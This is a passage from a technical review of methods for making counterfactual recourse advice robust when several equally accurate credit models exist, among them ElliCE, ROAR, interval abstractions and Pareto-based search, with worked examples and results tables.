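Raising acceptance from 58% to 100% tripled the cost, and more than half of that increase came after acceptance reached 87%. An applicant could reasonably settle for a change that the last few networks reject. On HELOC, the cost grew by a smaller factor. With θ = 10 and τ = 0.1, acceptance rose from 75% to 97% and the average cost from 0.88 to 1.49.

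The benefit of the special risk measure is less clear. With θ = 0.1, where the measure is almost the plain average, a limit of 0.5 gave an average cost of 1.73 and 77% acceptance. With θ = 10, a limit of 0.9 gave practically the same result. On this dataset, a lender could apparently have reached the same compromise by setting a stricter limit on the average loss. The averages also leave out applicants for whom the algorithm failed to meet the limit, so the results for stricter limits may describe easier cases.

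### A choice of compromises

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) keeps the models' losses separate instead of combining them into one number. The method searches within a fixed distance for changes that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allowed change is at least as good for every model and better for at least one. The person then chooses from the list of these changes.

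Suppose three changes have losses of (0.1, 0.6), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4) under two models. The third is not Pareto optimal because the second has a lower loss under both models. The first two are Pareto optimal, but if the second model accepts only losses up to 0.5, it rejects the first change. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't ensure joint validity, so a lender would still have to check each change on every model.

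Kinjo also argues that the approach ensures that no model's loss gets worse, but Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee this. If the original input had losses of (0.5, 0.5), the change with losses of (0.1, 0.6) would raise the second model's loss and could still be on the list. Requiring that no loss exceed its original value would fix this. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best changes found so far, and it isn't guaranteed to find the true Pareto-optimal set.

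The models in the experiments predict quantities, such as search interest in sake, rather than accept-or-reject decisions, so the experiments don't measure validity in the usual sense. On simulated data, where the true outcome is known, Kinjo checked how often a recommended change improved that outcome. In the harder of two simulations, a search across three models succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 63% for two established single-model methods. However, a search on the neural network alone succeeded every time, and its changes were only slightly larger. Adding a fourth model with more than twice the error of the others lowered the three-model result to 79%, which suggests that adding a poor model can make the recommendations worse.

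Kinjo suggests choosing from the list with a rule borrowed from ethics. A utilitarian rule would pick the change with the largest total improvement across the models, and a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls would pick the change whose smallest improvement under any model is largest. I think the analogy is limited, because these rules were meant for weighing people's interests against one another, and the applicant is the only person here with an interest in the result. A worse result under one model matters to the applicant only to the extent that the lender might use that model. If a lender is 90% likely to use one model and 10% likely to use another, the first should count for much more, but neither rule allows for that. Noorani and colleagues' measure can, by weighting each model in its average by the probability that the lender will use it.

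## Validity for models that were not in the ensemble

A change that produces the desired prediction from 12 listed models may fail on a thirteenth. The list is usually a small sample of the Rashomon set, and a search for the smallest change that works on every listed model stops as soon as the last one gives the desired prediction. The change therefore has no margin for a slightly stricter model.

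Suppose income is the only feature, and each model approves anyone whose income reaches its own threshold. A lender trains 12 models that differ only in their random seed and advises an applicant to reach the highest of the 12 thresholds. If the lender then trains one more model, each of the 13 is equally likely to have the highest threshold, so the new model has a 1/13 chance, or about 8%, of rejecting the advised income. The chance that 50 new models all accept it is 12/62, or about 19%. Starting with 100 models instead of 12 would raise that chance to 67%. With more features the problem can be worse, because the smallest change that satisfies all the original models may be in a direction where those models happen to require unusually little change.

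### An ellipsoid of good models

Turbal and colleagues developed ElliCE, which describes the nearly optimal models with a formula instead of a list. It looks for a change to the input that gives the desired prediction under all of these models.

Let ŵ be the weights of the trained model, which have the lowest loss. For weights w close to ŵ, the loss rises by about

½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The weights for which this rise is at most ε form an ellipsoid around ŵ, which is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. For linear models trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights, the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid. For logistic regression, which Turbal and colleagues use, the ellipsoid is an approximation.

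Each model in the ellipsoid gives a changed input x a score of w·x. The lowest of these scores is

worst-case score = ŵ·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x).

To derive this, we set u = w − ŵ, so that the score differs from the trained model's by u·x. We want the lowest value of u·x for which ½uᵀHu is at most ε. Substituting v = H^½u turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ε) and u·x into v·(H^−½x). This product is lowest when v has length √(2ε) and points away from H^−½x. Its value is then −√(2ε) times the length of H^−½x, which is the second term of the formula.

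Suppose ŵ = (1, 1), ε = 0.5, and H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then xᵀH⁻¹x is x₁²/4 + x₂², and 2ε is 1.

| Point | Trained model's score | xᵀH⁻¹x | Least favourable weights | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The trained model scores both points at 2, but the data constrain the second weight much less than the first. A model with zero weight on the second feature is still within the tolerance, and it gives (0, 2) a score of zero. Raising the second feature further would not help, because the score and the uncertainty grow at the same rate, so the worst-case score is still zero at (0, 10).

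Requiring a worst-case score that meets the target affects which change the method recommends. If an applicant at (0, 0) needs a score of 1, the trained model's nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71, but that point's worst-case score is 0.44. The nearest point with a worst-case score of 1 is about (1.27, 0.61). The applicant has to move twice as far to reach it, mostly along the first feature, whose weight the data constrain better.

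For linear models, the points that pass this test form a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two of them also passes. Each applicant therefore has exactly one nearest passing point in straight-line distance. Convexity also ensures that two applicants' counterfactuals are no farther apart than their original data, so nearly identical applicants can't receive very different advice.

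A second version of ElliCE calculates the worst-case score of every training record, discards those below the threshold and returns the nearest remaining record. Both versions can hold features fixed. Turbal and colleagues give an example from German Credit in which a 44-year-old applied for 10,127 Deutschmarks over 48 months. The first robust counterfactual reduced the loan to 7,584 marks over 37 months but also raised the applicant's age by ten years. With age and other immutable features fixed, the counterfactual required a loan of 7,073 marks over about 35 months and a registered telephone.

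### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers every model in the ellipsoid, including those nobody has trained, but it doesn't cover the true Rashomon set, whose boundary may lie outside the ellipsoid in some directions and inside it in others. The quadratic approximation to the loss is most accurate near ŵ, so the ellipsoid tends to match the Rashomon set less closely as ε grows.

For a neural network, ElliCE applies the formula only to the last layer. It freezes the earlier layers and replaces x in the formula with their output, h(x). The guarantee doesn't apply to a network trained from a new seed, because its weights differ in every layer. In the earlier example, two equally accurate models gave opposite scores to 20 self-employed people. The ellipsoid around one model could include the other only if the frozen layers already distinguished these 20 people from everyone else.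 The ellipsoid also can't contain a network with another architecture or a decision tree.

A network's loss can be completely flat in some directions, which would make the ellipsoid infinitely wide, so Turbal and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of H. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, adding 0.1 makes the ellipsoid ten times narrower. The constant therefore excludes some of the models that the data provide the least evidence against.

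A lender also has to choose ε. If it knows how much extra loss it would tolerate in a replacement model, Turbal and colleagues recommend an ε at least that large, and suggest adding 0.01 for safety. Otherwise, they suggest allowing a loss 10% above the trained model's, or choosing an ε that includes models within 5% of its accuracy. A larger ε always requires a larger change from the applicant, and if ε is too large, there may be no change that works. In the example, an ellipsoid with ε = 2.5 would include the weights (0, 0), which give everyone a score of zero, so no change could guarantee a positive score.

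### Limits on how far the weights can move

An older approach puts a limit on how much a model's parameters can change, whatever that does to its accuracy. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced it for lenders that update their models as their data change. They expected such updates to be small, so their method, ROAR, looks for the x′ that minimises

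the largest value, over all allowed shifts, of loss(x′) + λ · cost(x, x′),

where λ controls how much the cost counts. The allowed shifts form either a box, in which each parameter can change by a fixed amount, or a ball, which limits the overall size of the change. ROAR alternates between finding the shift that does the most damage to the current advice and adjusting the advice to withstand it. For a network, Upadhyay and colleagues first fit a linear model to its behaviour near the applicant, so ROAR protects against shifts in this linear model's weights.

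If each weight of a linear model can change by up to δ, the worst-case score is ŵ·x − δ(|x₁| + |x₂| + …). In the two-feature example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) then always have the same worst-case score, because δ is the same for both weights regardless of how well the data constrain each one.

The box can also include models that exceed the loss tolerance while excluding models within it. With a tolerance of 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the box includes the weights (0.5, 0.5), which raise the loss by 0.625, but excludes (1, 0), which is within the tolerance. Increasing δ to 1 adds (1, 0), but also (0, 0), which raises the loss by five times the tolerance.

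*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) applies limits of this kind to whole networks. It replaces every weight with an interval and uses mixed-integer programming to calculate the range of possible scores. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, both of its weights are 1, and the input is 2, so the score is 2. If each weight can change by 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, so a counterfactual that needs a score of 1.5 remains valid.

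A pass proves that the counterfactual is valid for every network within the limits, which tests on a few retrained networks can't do. A failure proves less, because the method overestimates the range of possible scores. For instance, the intervals let all the weights take their least favourable values at once, which a ball would not allow.

Turbal and colleagues point out a more basic weakness, which is that the effect of a single limit for all the weights depends on how the network is scaled. Multiplying a ReLU network's first layer by ten and dividing its last layer by ten leaves every score unchanged. In the example, the weights become 10 and 0.1, and a change of 0.1 can now reduce the second weight to zero. The lowest possible score falls from 1.62 to 0, so the same counterfactual fails even though the rescaled network gives the same scores as the original. ElliCE's ellipsoid adjusts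 to this rescaling, apart from the constant added to H.

How we measure the change in the model also matters. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, compare a limit α on each weight's change with a limit α on the sum of the changes. Under the second limit, the worst shift for a linear model puts the whole change into the weight of the feature with the largest value, so the score falls by α times that value. This lets them reduce a non-convex problem to two convex problems per feature, which they can solve exactly.

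The paper states the result for every finite L^p norm, but the argument works only for the L1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to the weights. Suppose the weight change is instead measured by straight-line distance (the L2 norm) and limited to 1, and the input is (1, 1). Changing one weight can then lower the score by at most 1, while spreading the change equally over both can lower it by about 1.41.

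The experiments use the L1 norm and measure a "price", defined as the worst-case loss plus λ times the cost. With logistic regression on German Credit and α = 0.5, the price was 0.20 when α limited the total change to the weights and 0.62 when it limited the change to each weight. For neural networks, the price was at least 18 times higher with the limit on each weight. But with 28 features, the same α allows 28 times as much total change when it applies to each weight. The price is therefore lower under the limit on the total mostly because the guarantee covers a smaller set of model changes.

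Kyaw and colleagues acknowledge that the models they guard against may perform very differently on the data. They tested their advice on a model trained on a later version of the data. When they needed only moderate validity on that model, ROAR with a limit on each weight gave a better trade-off than their own method. They suggest that the later model may have been much further from the original than α allowed.

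Bounded change is still a reasonable choice for the problem it was designed for. A lender that slightly adjusts the same network every month has good reason to limit how far the network's weights move.

### Tests on retrained and altered networks

Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on three groups of networks, keeping only those whose training loss stayed within a tolerance. In the results below, the tolerance was 10% of the original network's loss.

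- The first group consisted of networks retrained with new seeds.
- For the second, they added random noise to the trained network's weights, a technique called dropout.
- For the third, they pushed the weights in harmful directions and stopped just before the loss exceeded the tolerance.

A counterfactual counted as robust only if every network in the group assigned it the desired class. The table compares three methods: the version of ElliCE that returns real records, interval abstractions, and Hamman and colleagues' stability test. Each cell gives the share of robust counterfactuals, with the average straight-line distance in brackets.

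| Dataset and networks | ElliCE | Interval abstractions | Stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, new seeds | 100% (3.53) | 100% (4.00) | 83% (3.12) |
| HELOC, random noise | 100% (4.91) | 100% (5.67) | 1% (3.07) |
| HELOC, harmful changes | 100% (5.06) | 96% (5.70) | 0% (2.77) |
| German Credit, new seeds | 100% (3.48) | 98% (3.45) | 99% (3.47) |
| German Credit, random noise | 100% (4.32) | 99% (4.00) | 97% (4.03) |
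| German Credit, harmful changes | 100% (4.00) | 100% (3.99) | 99% (4.23) |
| COMPAS, new seeds | 100% (1.12) | 100% (1.20) | 42% (0.72) |
| COMPAS, random noise | 81% (1.65) | 100% (1.92) | 0% (0.63) |
| COMPAS, harmful changes | 43% (1.79) | 78% (2.31) | 0% (0.60) |

On HELOC, ElliCE was at least as robust as interval abstractions and required changes about 12% shorter. On German Credit, the three methods differed little. On COMPAS, interval abstractions did better on both groups of altered networks but required longer changes. Increasing the constant in H from 0.001 to 0.1 raised ElliCE's COMPAS results to 100% for random noise and 99.8% for harmful changes to the networks, so its weaker results came partly from that setting.

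Counterfactuals found with the stability test almost always failed on altered HELOC and COMPAS networks, but they were also much closer to the original inputs. Turbal and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't always search further from the input when a stricter threshold would require it.

On the Diabetes dataset, the version of ElliCE that can choose any point produced counterfactuals that were robust for 98% of people under both new seeds and harmful changes, compared with 86% and 31% for ROAR. ROAR's counterfactuals required smaller changes, at 1.86 compared with 2.15 and 3.22 for ElliCE.

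Turbal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are usually most robust on retrained networks, and most rows of the table show this. On the Parkinson's dataset, however, ElliCE's counterfactuals with the larger constant were robust for over 99% of people on both groups of altered networks but for only 61% on retrained ones. Retraining changes the layers that ElliCE holds fixed, so those layers may matter here. ROAR and the stability test did no better on retrained networks, at 59% and 58%.

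These results depend on tuning. For each method, Turbal and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest validity and robustness on a validation sample. A lender could do the same with networks it generates itself, but it can't tune ε against a replacement it hasn't trained yet.

ElliCE's advantage in speed is clearer. On HELOC, it found real records for a whole validation sample in 1.8 seconds, while the stability test took 7 and interval abstractions took 242. On COMPAS, it was 685 times faster than interval abstractions. The lender calculates and inverts H once, and each test after that takes only a short matrix calculation. Searching for new points can take longer. On the Parkinson's networks, it took ElliCE 112 seconds and the stability test 26, although ElliCE took 1.4 seconds with the larger constant.

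### Listed and unseen models

Jabbari tested whether advice found using one set of models also holds for models outside that set. For each of six datasets, Jabbari searched for advice using 12 networks with the same architecture, then checked it on 50 more networks, trained from new starting weights and with different features left out.

The experiment compared three searches. The first, adapted from Leofante and colleagues, looks for the least-cost change that is valid for all 12 networks. The other two, ORPM and an exact search with a time limit, look for the change within a budget that makes the lowest of the 12 scores as high as possible. The table shows the share of people whose change was valid for all 12 listed networks, and then the share whose change was valid for all 50 unseen ones.

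| Dataset (budget) | Least-cost search | Exact search for the highest minimum score | ORPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (3) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| COMPAS (3) | 92%, 0% | 92%, 90% | 92%, 90% |
| Polish bankruptcy (3) | 94%, 0% | 88%, 78% | 94%, 88% |
| German Credit (3) | 94%, 0% | 76%, 14% | 94%, 20% |
| Give Me Some Credit (75) | 66%, 0% | 96%, 88% | 92%, 92% |
| ACSIncome (7.5) | 100%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

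Almost all of the least-cost changes failed. Each dataset had 50 people, so the 2% success rate on ACSIncome is one person. This is far below the 19% in the one-feature example, which suggests that the least-cost changes depended on peculiarities of the 12 networks as well as on the strictest threshold among them. However, a change counts as a failure if even one unseen network rejects it, so most of the unseen networks may still have accepted most of the changes.

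Both of the other searches did far better on most datasets, so the margin they leave probably matters more than the algorithm. Applicants may have to change more to get that margin, because these searches can use the whole budget, while the least-cost search stops as soon as it succeeds. Even with a margin, only 20% of ORPM's changes on German Credit, which has 67 input features after encoding, were valid for all the unseen networks.

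Jabbari ran a similar test of ORPM and ElliCE on linear models. The list had 24 models, and the 50 unseen models were drawn from the kind of ellipsoid ElliCE uses and filtered by accuracy. Each cell again gives the share for listed models first, then for unseen models.

| Dataset (budget) | ORPM | ElliCE |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (2) | 79%, 78.5% | 69.5%, 70% |
| COMPAS (2) | 59.5%, 30.5% | 37.5%, 36% |
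| COMPAS (5) | 94%, 72.5% | 76.5%, 89.5% |
| Polish bankruptcy (2) | 91.5%, 88% | 33.5%, 39.5% |
| German Credit (2) | 57%, 35.5% | 5%, 10% |
| German Credit (5) | 100%, 99% | 25.5%, 27% |
| ACSIncome (3) | 74%, 65% | 60%, 58.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit (50) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 99% |

On unseen models, ORPM matched or beat ElliCE at every budget on four datasets: Synthetic, Polish bankruptcy, German Credit and ACSIncome. ElliCE had higher averages on COMPAS, but the confidence intervals overlap. ElliCE's lead was much larger on Give Me Some Credit, and doubling the budget to 100 did not change it.

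A budget of 50 on that dataset means 50 standard deviations, which may explain ORPM's collapse. At that distance, a difference of 0.1 in one weight can change the score by 5. ORPM only has to find a direction in which all 24 listed models give higher scores. If an unseen model gives lower scores in that direction, it will reject the applicant more firmly the further they move. ElliCE subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, and Jabbari's version also shortens a change after finding that it passes.

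The results for listed models favour ORPM, which optimises for exactly those models. On German Credit, ElliCE also did much worse than ORPM on the unseen linear models, although these should favour ElliCE because they come from the kind of set it protects against. ORPM's changes satisfied all 50 unseen models for 99% of people. The fixed budget is probably one reason for ElliCE's worse result, because protecting against the whole ellipsoid can require a larger change than the budget allows.

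A sample of 50 random models rarely includes one close to the worst case. If we draw models evenly from an ellipsoid with p parameters, the standard deviation of their scores for a given input is the worst-case drop divided by √(p + 2). German Credit has 68 parameters, including the constant term, so the standard deviation is about 12% of the worst-case drop, and the lowest of 50 scores will typically fall by only about a quarter of that drop. On COMPAS, which has eight parameters, it will fall by about two-thirds. When there are many features, a test on random models therefore reveals little of ElliCE's extra protection.

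Whether a guarantee for the whole set of equally accurate models is worthwhile depends on how the lender will choose its next model. If it will pick one at random from a known training procedure, it can test its advice on fresh models from the same procedure. If 50 models that were not used to find a recommended change all accept it, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of models from that procedure would reject it. If someone might choose the model because it rejects particular applicants, a random check does not provide this assurance, and only a guarantee for the whole set is sufficient.
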